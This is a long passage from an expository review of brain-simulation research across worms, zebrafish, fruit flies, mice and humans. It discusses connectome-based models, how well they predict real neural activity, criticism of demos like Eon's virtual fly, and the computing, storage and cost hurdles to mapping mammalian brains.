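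Haspel and colleagues expect to need thousands of hours of experiments. As of September 2025, they hadn't published a detailed plan or a budget. The work looks feasible, since worms are cheap to keep and a strain already exists in which every neuron responds to light and its activity can be measured. If the project still failed, that would be strong evidence that simulation needs more biological detail than most of its supporters assume.

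### Recording most of a fish's brain

Researchers have excellent recordings of the zebrafish larva's brain but no finished map, the reverse of their problem with the worm. A five-day-old larva has about 100,000 neurons, which fire spikes as ours do. Its body is transparent, so researchers can image nearly the whole brain under a microscope while the animal is alive. By 2013, they could record about 80,000 neurons at once.

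Those recordings captured only about one image per second. Some of the fish's motor neurons fire bursts of 40 to 50 spikes per second, so one image may blur dozens of spikes together, and the recordings don't show the order in which neurons fired. A newer method uses proteins that respond to voltage instead of calcium. It has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 images per second, but so far in only one fish.

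Researchers also have to hold the fish's head still in a gel. In many experiments, its tail is free or electrodes pick up the signals to its muscles, and a display moves in response as if the fish were swimming. This works for simple responses but not for hunting, where freely swimming fish prefer to strike from below. In the fastest common imaging method, the fish can also see the microscope's laser, which may affect the activity researchers are trying to measure.

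A wiring map of the larval zebrafish brain is well under way. In 2022, Svara and colleagues published electron microscope images of nearly an entire brain, detailed enough to show its synapses. Software has traced the neurons and found the synapses, but people still have to correct its mistakes. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the corrections to take a few more years.

### Models of the fish

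Work on a small part of the fish's brain suggests that wiring can sometimes predict function quite well. To hold its eyes still after moving them, the fish needs neurons that keep a steady signal of where the eyes should point. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the brainstem that does this. In their very simple model, each neuron's activity was a weighted sum of its inputs. They based the size of each weight on the number of synapses, and its sign on earlier studies of which neurons excite and which inhibit.

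The model correctly predicted how strongly the neurons in each group respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is more encouraging than any result from the worm, because the wiring of one animal predicted activity in others. But the researchers already knew what the circuit was for and which connections were excitatory or inhibitory, which the worm's map doesn't show. The circuit also contains only about 3 percent of the brain's neurons.

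simZFish, also from 2024, models a behaviour from the senses to the muscles. When the scene around a larva drifts, as it would if a current were carrying the fish away, the larva swims to keep its place. The developers used recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish to design a network in which each unit stands for the average activity of many similar neurons. Two cameras act as the eyes, and the body has seven segments that push against simulated water. The developers also built a robot with the same control system, and it held its position in moving water using vision alone. This is a strong test of that one behaviour. The model doesn't use a connectome, however, and leaves out nearly everything else that the fish can do.

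ZAPBench is a benchmark for predicting activity across a whole fish brain. It contains two hours of recordings from a single fish, covering more than 70,000 neurons at about one image per second during nine tasks, such as swimming against a moving pattern or reacting to flashes. A forecasting model is given a stretch of activity, predicts what comes next, and is scored by the average size of its errors.

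Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this directly from the three-dimensional video, without first picking out the neurons. They trained it on about 70 percent of the recording and left out one of the nine tasks. Given only a short stretch of past activity, the network predicted better than models that work from each neuron's separate signal, and given a longer stretch, it did about as well as they did. On the held-out task, its advantage was clearest when predicting one step ahead and shrank for later steps. Training it first on two other fish didn't help.

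Forecasting is understandably difficult, since the training data amount to about 5,000 images, while 70,000 neurons could have nearly 5 billion one-way connections. If the wiring isn't built into the network, training has to identify which connections matter from very little evidence.

Researchers are also mapping the brain of this particular fish, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Modellers would then have wiring and activity from the same animal, so they could rule out most of those 5 billion connections and see whether the forecasts improve. If the forecasts hardly improved, modellers would face the same problem with the fish as with the worm.

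## What does the simulated fruit fly show?

Unlike the larval zebrafish, the adult fruit fly has a finished wiring map. Software can also predict from the electron microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it probably excites or inhibits other neurons. Flies have complex behaviour, including navigation, social interaction and learning. This makes the fly the best test so far of Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that modellers can copy a brain without first understanding it.

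### From synapse counts to spikes

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, so the neurons differ only in their connections. The strength of a connection is

$$w = s \times n \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

Here *n* is the number of synapses, taken from the wiring map, and *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits, based on the chemical predictions. The modellers took the neurons' other settings from earlier work on flies and adjusted only the 0.275.

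Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. When A fires, the spike reaches B after 1.8 milliseconds and adds 27.5 millivolts to B's input. B fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest, but this spike raises it by only 4.3 millivolts, at a peak about 9 milliseconds after the input arrives. The voltage rises much less than the input because the input fades four times as fast as the voltage responds.

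Whether B fires therefore depends on what else arrives, and when:

| What reaches B | Highest rise (mV) | Does B fire? |
|---|---|---|
| One spike through 100 excitatory synapses | 4.3 | No |
| A second such spike 5 ms later | 7.0 (threshold) | Yes |
| A second such spike 30 ms later | 5.7 | No |
| One such spike, plus one through 40 inhibitory synapses at the same moment | 2.6 | No |

A single spike would be enough if A made at least 162 synapses onto B.

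The model's neurons are all silent until the modellers stimulate some of them. To simulate a taste of sugar, they make the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random, averaging perhaps 100 spikes per second, and see which other neurons start to fire. Simulating one second of activity takes about five minutes on one processor thread.

### Predictions about feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment, so Shiu and colleagues treated firing in MN9 as a sign that the fly would try to feed. They had chosen the value 0.275 to make a strong sugar signal drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate, which means that MN9's response to sugar is partly built in. Predicting which neurons carry the signal is a better test, because nobody could get a hundred separate predictions right by adjusting one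 number.

The largest experiment covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. In the model, the researchers made each type fire 50 times per second and noted whether MN9 responded. In living flies, they switched on the same types with light and watched the proboscis.

| | Living flies extended the proboscis | Living flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
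| Model predicted that they wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. However, most types have no effect on the proboscis, so always predicting "no effect" would have been correct for 87 percent of them. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false positive.

Some of the model's other predictions were new. The Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier research had suggested that they attract flies to it. The model predicted that they would instead suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. When the researchers switched on the Ir94e neurons in living flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still extended the proboscis for strong sugar. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response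 to both. The model had predicted all of this from the wiring, without any information about what the neurons were for.

When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real strengths. This comparison favours the real wiring a little, because the modellers had chosen the value of 0.275 to suit it. Still, the difference is too large for the network's size alone to explain the result.

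### Predictions about grooming

Grooming is a more independent test, because the modellers hadn't used it to set anything in the model. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there trigger movements that clean the antennae. Earlier experiments had identified four types of neuron that pass the signal on. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 of the sensory neurons in the model, all four types responded.

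The model also predicted that only one of two groups of these sensory neurons would strongly activate a key grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies matched this. Both groups connect directly to the grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, so a person reading the map would probably have expected both to activate it. In the model, the group with 78 synapses also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, which cancels the group's direct effect. Nobody had yet tested that explanation in living flies.

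A separate project used a connectome-based model to find ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming movements. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* reports that activating one inhibitory type made living flies stop grooming almost at once, as the model had predicted.

### Where the model goes wrong

Some of the model's mistakes follow from the assumption that neurons are silent until something excites them. In living flies, switching on a neuron type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Phantom inhibits a second type, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, which drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active in the fly, Phantom can silence it and so stop it from inhibiting Roundup. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation.

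Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in living flies, but the model predicted that it wouldn't. Usnea may work by releasing neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, as the worm models did. The researchers blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, and the flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced.

The results also depend on how the modellers treat glutamate, which about 24 percent of the fly's neurons release. Glutamate can excite or inhibit other neurons, but Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent. Changing the 0.275 value by 30 percent in either direction had much less effect, and the model was still right 85 to 88 percent of the time.

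The researchers don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate in absolute terms, and they mostly compare one condition with another. The model's connections also never change, so unlike a real fly, it can't learn that a smell means food.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Most of the 164 come from the 106-type experiment, which had many easy "no" answers. Without that experiment, the figure is 84 percent. The predictions are mostly yes-or-no claims about neurons, such as whether a type responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The model has no body, so none of the predictions test how closely a simulated fly's movements match a real one's.

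News reports have made this less clear. El Español's *Científicos de EEUU logran 'subir' el cerebro de una mosca* (2026) says that a virtual fly behaves like a real one 95 percent of the time. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* says that it reproduces behaviour with 91 percent accuracy. The 91 percent figure probably comes from the 164 predictions. The 95 percent figure might come from the 101 correct answers out of 106, but El Español gives no source.

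### Eon's virtual fly

Both articles are about a demonstration by Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that lists one of the Shiu paper's authors among its staff. In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks, orients itself and reacts to its surroundings. The fly's brain is based on Shiu and colleagues' model. Its body is NeuroMechFly, an open-source model that moves in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

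Connecting the brain model to the body model is the difficult part. The wiring map came from a scan of the brain alone, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the legs. According to Cuarto Poder, Eon instead linked signals from the brain model to movement patterns in the body model.

Suppose there is food to the fly's left. The brain model might produce more activity in neurons associated with turning left, and the linking software might convert that activity into an instruction to walk left. A separate walking program could then work out how to move the six legs. The video would show a fly walking gracefully to its food, but the brain model would have supplied only the direction. The video could look the same if the brain model also controlled the timing of each step, which would be a much greater achievement.

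People outside Eon couldn't tell how much the brain model contributed to the fly's behaviour. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. According to El Español, Eon says the behaviour comes from the simulated brain and not from a separately trained controller. That may be true, but others can't check it unless Eon releases the connecting code.

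### Maps that include the nerve cord

The FlyWire Consortium's 2024 map, which Shiu and colleagues used, covers only the brain of one female fly. It leaves out the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to our spinal cord and sends commands to the legs and wings. Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that people spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing before the map was first released.

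Two larger maps followed in 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single fly, with around 160,000 neurons and 100 million synaptic connections. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, the team found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours, with no single control centre in the brain.

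If that is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what makes a fly walk. It is also a reason not to treat the nerve cord as a simple cable that a few lines of code could replace.

In September, Cell published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord by researchers at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, and their collaborators. The map contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Google's software separated the neurons in the images, and experts at Janelia and Cambridge corrected the results and labelled the neurons. Janelia has also imaged a female fly's central nervous system and begun to reconstruct it.

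### Flies that play video games

Anyone could download the male map, and within days people were posting videos of virtual flies that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, ran the shooter Doom or traded cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of the ones with code he could find didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement.

In a full loop, the picture on the screen would activate the fly's visual neurons, and activity would pass through the mapped connections to its motor neurons. Their activity would determine the next move in the game, which would change the picture. A fly that plays well this way must be using what it sees.

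The Beat Saber fly's developer said it had trained too heavily on one piece of music and couldn't play others. Mineault says the fly doesn't use its visual input much. A player who has memorised when to swing for one song can do well with the screen off. Other projects add a flexible trained network on top of the fly's wiring, or let training change the strengths of the wiring's connections. Mineault likes these projects but points out that training could probably have produced the same results without the connectome.

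His criticism applies to serious research too, because if training can make almost any network play a game, it might also make almost any network walk.

### Does the real wiring help a virtual fly walk?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, tested whether the fly's wiring makes a difference. Their model, FlyGM, has a unit for each neuron in the FlyWire map. Each unit holds 32 numbers, written *h*, and updates them from its neighbours:

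$$h_v(\text{next}) = f\left(\sum_u W_{vu}\,h_u,\ \eta_v\right)$$

*W*<sub>vu</sub> is the number of excitatory synapses from neuron *u* to neuron *v*, minus the number of inhibitory ones. If *v* receives 12 excitatory synapses from one neuron and 5 inhibitory synapses from another, it adds 12 times the first neuron's numbers and subtracts 5 times the second's. The wiring stays fixed while training adjusts the function *f*, which all the units share, and the settings η<sub>v</sub>, which differ for each unit.

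Training also creates the connections to the body. One trained component compresses 1,253 measurements from the virtual fly's eyes, joints and other sensors into 32 numbers and sends all of them to every sensory neuron. A second component turns the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. It has to replace the nerve cord, which the map doesn't include.

FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing walking program. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which software tries variations and keeps those that earn more reward.

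The most important control was a rewired network, in which every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but has different partners. For example, if neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, rewiring might connect A to D and C to B. The researchers also trained a completely random network and a standard layered network, which had no brain wiring and more adjustable numbers than FlyGM. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees. In the sharp turn, the fly has to turn at about 400 degrees per second.

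| Network | Straight | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random, all connections equal | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard layered network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best in every column, and it also learned to imitate the walking program faster. Jin and colleagues highlight the sharp turn, where full FlyGM's error was 5.3 degrees smaller than the rewired network's. But they gave the rewired network no synapse counts or signs, so the fairer comparison is with the second row, where the real wiring's advantage is 2.6 degrees. That is still good evidence that the pattern of connections helps.

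Removing the individual settings from the equal-connection version of FlyGM raised its error in the sharp turn from 11.0 to 13.2 degrees, almost as much as rewiring did. Removing them from the full version raised the error by only about 0.9 degrees, so synapse counts and signs may supply some of the same information as the settings.

FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that made Shiu and colleagues' predictions worse. Both models do well at their own tasks, even though at least one of them must have the wrong sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for many connections. FlyGM's good walking therefore isn't evidence that its neurons behave like a fly's.

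### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made that point by building a virtual animal that couldn't be right, with the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* controlling a fly's body. The worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

The researchers set the strengths of the worm's connections from its synapse counts and chemicals, and training didn't change them. The fly body's 148 sensors reported the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including neurons that detect chemicals or touch in a real worm. A trained network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons, of which Brunton and colleagues count 140, into commands for 42 motors in the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted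 this network until the body imitated recordings of real walking flies.

The virtual animal walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour doesn't show that a model's brain is realistic. They think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning happened in the output network. Engineers already build systems in which a fixed random network turns its input into many different signals, and training only has to find a useful combination of them.

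Brunton and colleagues didn't test that claim. In the reviews published with the paper in August 2026, one reviewer asks them to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network. Another points out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring might contain rhythms useful for walking. A third suspects that some behaviours, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to get from the worm's wiring than others. The first reviewer also notes that the study is mainly a response to Eon, but Eon published so little about its methods that Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own design to criticise.

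So the experiment shows that a simulated fly can walk well with the wrong wiring, but not that wiring makes no difference. In FlyGM, the rewired fly also had the wrong connections, yet its error in straight walking was only about two degrees larger than with the real wiring. The real wiring still did better, and the difference grew in harder turns. A video of a single walking fly can't show this, because viewers would need to see the rewired fly as well.

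### Separating the wiring from the training

Each study lacks a control that would be fairly easy to run. Brunton and colleagues could train the same output network on the worm's wiring and on twenty random networks. If the random networks produced walking just as well, the result would not depend on the worm's particular wiring. Jin and colleagues could give the rewired network the same synapse counts and signs as the real one, shuffled along with the connections. If the 5.3-degree gap then shrank to 2 degrees, most of the original gap would have come from the synapse counts and signs that the first rewired network lacked.

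Researchers could also try a less drastic rewiring that swaps partners only among neurons of the same type. This would keep the brain's broad layout, which swapping partners at random throughout the brain destroys along with the fine detail. If the fly still walked as well as before, engineers would need only the layout, not the exact connections. That would support Yamakawa's approach and make a complete map less valuable for building AI.

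To show that the model works as a fly does, researchers need to test its predictions about something the training didn't reward. These controls wouldn't be enough, because a model can get better at controlling the body without working more like a fly. If a model learned only from leg movements, for example, researchers could silence one named neuron in it, see whether it staggers to the left, and then check whether a living fly does the same when that neuron is silenced. A model that predicts many such results correctly probably uses its neurons in roughly the way the fly does. Shiu and colleagues' model has passed more tests of this kind than any virtual fly with a body, and it needed no training apart from the choice of one number.

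### Janelia's embodied fly

A team including Mason McGill of Janelia has tried to use anatomy to connect the fly's brain and body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily report, describes the model, which McGill presented at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in November 2026. The researchers reconstructed the fly's body from high-resolution images. They then linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals.

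This leaves less of the link between neurons and movement to be set by training. In FlyGM and the worm-controlled fly, a trained network could send any neuron's activity to any leg, whereas in Janelia's model, a motor neuron that bends one joint in the real fly has to bend the same joint in the virtual one.

When the team told the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that run from the brain down to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies making similar movements. When the team activated those neurons while the virtual fly was walking forward, it turned, which shows that they control steering in the model.

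The approach had already worked for vision. In 2024, McGill and others built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in videos, which they guessed was the system's purpose. They did not train it on recordings of neural activity, but its predictions of how each neuron would respond to motion matched recordings from real flies.

Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped make the brain-and-cord map, called the new method very promising and said she looked forward to trying the model once the team releases it. The team has presented the work at a conference, but it hasn't yet been peer reviewed. Other researchers will want to know how much of the steering remains when they rewire the nerve cord and retrain the model.

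## How close are simulations of mouse and human brains?

Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them models a particular person's brain. That would require a map of the brain's wiring, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, let alone a human one. News about a "virtual brain" often confuses simulating enough neurons with modelling a particular brain. The first depends mostly on supercomputers, which are nearly good enough, while the second depends on measurements of real brains, which so far cover very little of the mouse or human brain.

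### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, mostly with money from the Swiss government. He wanted to build detailed models of rodent brain tissue and, eventually, of whole brains. Since nobody had a wiring map of the tissue, his team generated a plausible one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the method had three main steps:

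1. The team placed model neurons of 60 shapes at the densities that anatomists had measured.
2. It adjusted the ion channels in each type of neuron until the model responded to electric current as real cells do in a dish.
3. It connected neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then removed connections until the density of synapses matched real tissue.

The project's most important recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and covers part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Its spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living rats. When the team simulated whisker movement, the neurons responded with realistic timing, to within milliseconds.

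However, like other models fitted to recordings, it could match this activity for the wrong reasons. The critic Yves Frégnac described the aim as a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", rather than one with measured connections. The whisker test also used recordings from the wrong place, since the model represents a part of the cortex that whiskers mostly don't activate. The project ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

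In 2013, the European Union chose the much bigger Human Brain Project as a ten-year flagship project with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Markram was its first leader, and its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow goals, and new leaders took over the following year. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and shared research tools called EBRAINS, but not a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a human brain.

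Spending the full billion wouldn't have solved the wiring problem, because a synapse-level map of one human brain would cost trillions even at the prices of recent zebrafish work.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

Supercomputer simulations have become much larger and faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier run on Japan's K computer, in which a network of 1.86 billion neurons took about 41 minutes to simulate one second. Later runs have come closer to real time with far more neurons, or with far more detail in each one:

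| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | Rules based on anatomy |
| Human brain, Digital Twin Brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | Brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 | Atlases of cell types and pathways |
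| Human brain, CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Brain scans |

The mouse cortex simulation has the fewest neurons in the table, but they are the most detailed. Each is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments, so the simulation can follow a signal from branch to branch, which a point neuron can't do. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) says the model's design came from two databases at the Allen Institute in Seattle. The databases describe the types of cell and the pathways between brain regions, but not which neuron connects to which.

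The model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Anton Arkhipov, who co-led the work and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it "complete or accurate". He thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

### Where the human-scale wiring comes from

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest simulation in the table. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and used an MRI scan to estimate how many neurons belong in each. A second kind of scan tracks how water moves through the brain. Because water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, this scan shows roughly which blocks are connected. The program uses it to calculate a connection probability for each pair of blocks.

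If 1 percent of the connections from block A go to block B, a neuron in A that makes 1,000 connections will send about 10 of them to B. The program randomly picks which neurons in B receive them. With different random numbers, nearly every neuron in the model would have different partners, but the model would fit the scan just as well.

Feng and colleagues take advantage of this to save memory. Their program doesn't have to store a neuron's connections, because it can regenerate them from the same random numbers each time the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating connections and using a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. The method wouldn't work with a real connectome, since nobody knows a formula that generates one. It also requires connections that never change, so a model that uses it can't learn.

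The results provide little evidence about whether the model behaves like a brain. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons in normal and epileptic versions of the model, and describe the epileptic firing as more irregular. They don't compare either version with recordings of single neurons, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between simulations of this kind and functional MRI.

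Digital Twin Brain adjusted its model's settings to match functional MRI scans taken while people judged pictures. The simulated signals then had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, partly because of that adjustment. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different wirings could produce the same signal. After further training, the model's predictions of how people would rate the emotion in the pictures had a correlation of 0.655 with their actual ratings.

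A bigger simulation is not necessarily more capable. Spaun does eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons. CerebroSim has about 34,000 times as many, but Feng and colleagues report no task that it can do. Size might still matter for some questions. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a plan to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex is more sceptical and says "We can't actually build brains".

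### How much computing power a brain needs

The web edition by Zanichelli and colleagues estimates what it would take to simulate each brain:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 to 3 petabytes |
| Calculations per second | 5 to 10 quadrillion | About 10 quintillion |

The memory CerebroSim needed roughly matches the estimate for a human brain. Running the whole-brain model took at least 4,608 nodes of LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen, and those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total. LineShine has a theoretical peak of about 2.7 quintillion calculations per second, roughly a quarter of the web edition's estimate of what a human brain needs.

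The simulation used only about 1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it ran on. Spikes are small messages sent to scattered places, and moving them takes much more effort than the arithmetic they trigger. The average message was 357 bytes, but the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider memory and the links between processors the main hardware limits.

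Speed would also matter for AGI. If Digital Twin Brain could do a job, it would take between 22 and 40 days to do the work of one eight-hour day. Faster hardware could fix that, but it wouldn't supply the missing wiring.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse and of human

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had corrected the software's tracing of just over 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

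Before preserving the mouse's brain for this map, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same region while the animal was awake, in 14 sessions over six days. They therefore have both wiring and activity from one animal, an advantage that modellers of the worm lack. But many fibres enter the cube from elsewhere, so anyone who simulates it still has to invent much of its input.

The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a person with epilepsy, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. Their software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the original release included only 104 fully proofread cells. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that pace, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million people a year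 of full-time work.

### The cost of a whole map

Zanichelli and colleagues report a cost of about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. Their short summary of the report uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing by the number of neurons shows how far the price would have to fall:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
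| Budget | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Budget per neuron | About $14 | About $1.16 |
| Total cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The price per neuron has to fall about sevenfold for the mouse and 86-fold for the human. The required fall is probably larger, because mammalian neurons are bigger and more complicated. Brain volume per neuron is about 800 cubic micrometres in the zebrafish larva, 6,300 in the mouse and 14,000 in the human. If cost rises in proportion to tissue volume, the price per cubic micrometre has to fall about 55-fold for the mouse and 1,500-fold for the human.

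The original worm connectome of 1986 cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. A drop to $100 over about 40 years means the cost halved roughly every five years. At that pace, it would reach $14 around 2040 and $1.16 around 2060, even without allowing for the larger neurons. The summary's trend is much steeper and approaches $1 by 2030.

Recent progress has been faster than the long-run average. In the fruit fly, the human work per neuron fell from about 11 hours in a 2018 study to 19 minutes in the FlyWire project. A new method from E11 Bio, a research organisation, might bring another large drop. It makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, so that each neuron carries a kind of barcode. If a fibre seems to end at a damaged spot, software can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times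 as accurate as an ordinary single-colour method, but nobody has tried it on a whole brain.

Research funding is less predictable. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping whole brains. One of its main projects, a $33 million effort to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, seems to have lost NIH support because the agency's priorities changed in 2025, although the work appears to be continuing.

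### Storing the images

The images also require enormous storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, so a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels. In their September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which gives 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes. The web edition gives about 0.5 exabytes, probably because they allow one byte per voxel there.

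The estimates for a human brain differ in the same way, with 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes) in the report and 1 to 1.4 in the web edition. One compression method can shrink such images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the report's mouse figure to about 8 petabytes. The uncompressed human sample already takes up 1.4 petabytes, a few times less, so storage probably won't prevent a mouse map. The human brain would still need at least 16 exabytes by the report's figures.

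### Why mapping outruns recording

Because a preserved brain stays still, researchers can photograph its slices one at a time, for years if necessary, or finish sooner by using more microscopes. One estimate is that 30,000 electron microscopes could image a human brain within a decade. That would be extremely expensive today, but it wouldn't require new physics.

Recording, by contrast, requires a living animal, and a spike that nobody records is lost. To see how all of a brain's neurons work together, researchers would have to record them at the same time. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper, but each probe detects only the neurons near it.

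The largest recordings in mice cover up to a million neurons, about 1.4 percent of the brain, but at two images per second they are too slow to show individual spikes. Another method can detect spikes at 400 images per second, but only in about 300 neurons at once. Recording all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain at 400 images per second would produce 28 billion measurements every second, about 14,000 times as many as the million-neuron recordings.

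The gap is much larger in humans. The best optical methods require genetically engineered neurons, so researchers must use electrodes. During brain surgery, a single probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes, while the brain moved with each heartbeat and breath. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

Modellers of mammalian brains will therefore have to predict what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Researchers have had some success with this in the fly and in the zebrafish's eye-movement circuit, but nobody knows yet whether it will work for a mouse. If it doesn't, even a perfect map of a human brain wouldn't be enough to simulate it.

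### Models of the mouse's visual cortex

For now, the best mammalian models cover small regions where recordings are good. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and surrounded it with 179,000 point neurons so that the cells at its edge had neighbours. A separate component turns a film into the spikes the thalamus would send to the cortex, so experimenters can show the model any film.

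The modellers took cell densities and connection strengths from many experiments and adjusted the connections, layer by layer, until the model's firing resembled recordings from real mice. They also varied the circuit to see which version responded most realistically to moving stripes, and used the results to predict how the cortex is wired. Independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

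In 2023, researchers found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electric currents at different depths in the cortex. They improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections, which suggests that matching firing rates alone hadn't been enough to get the circuit right.

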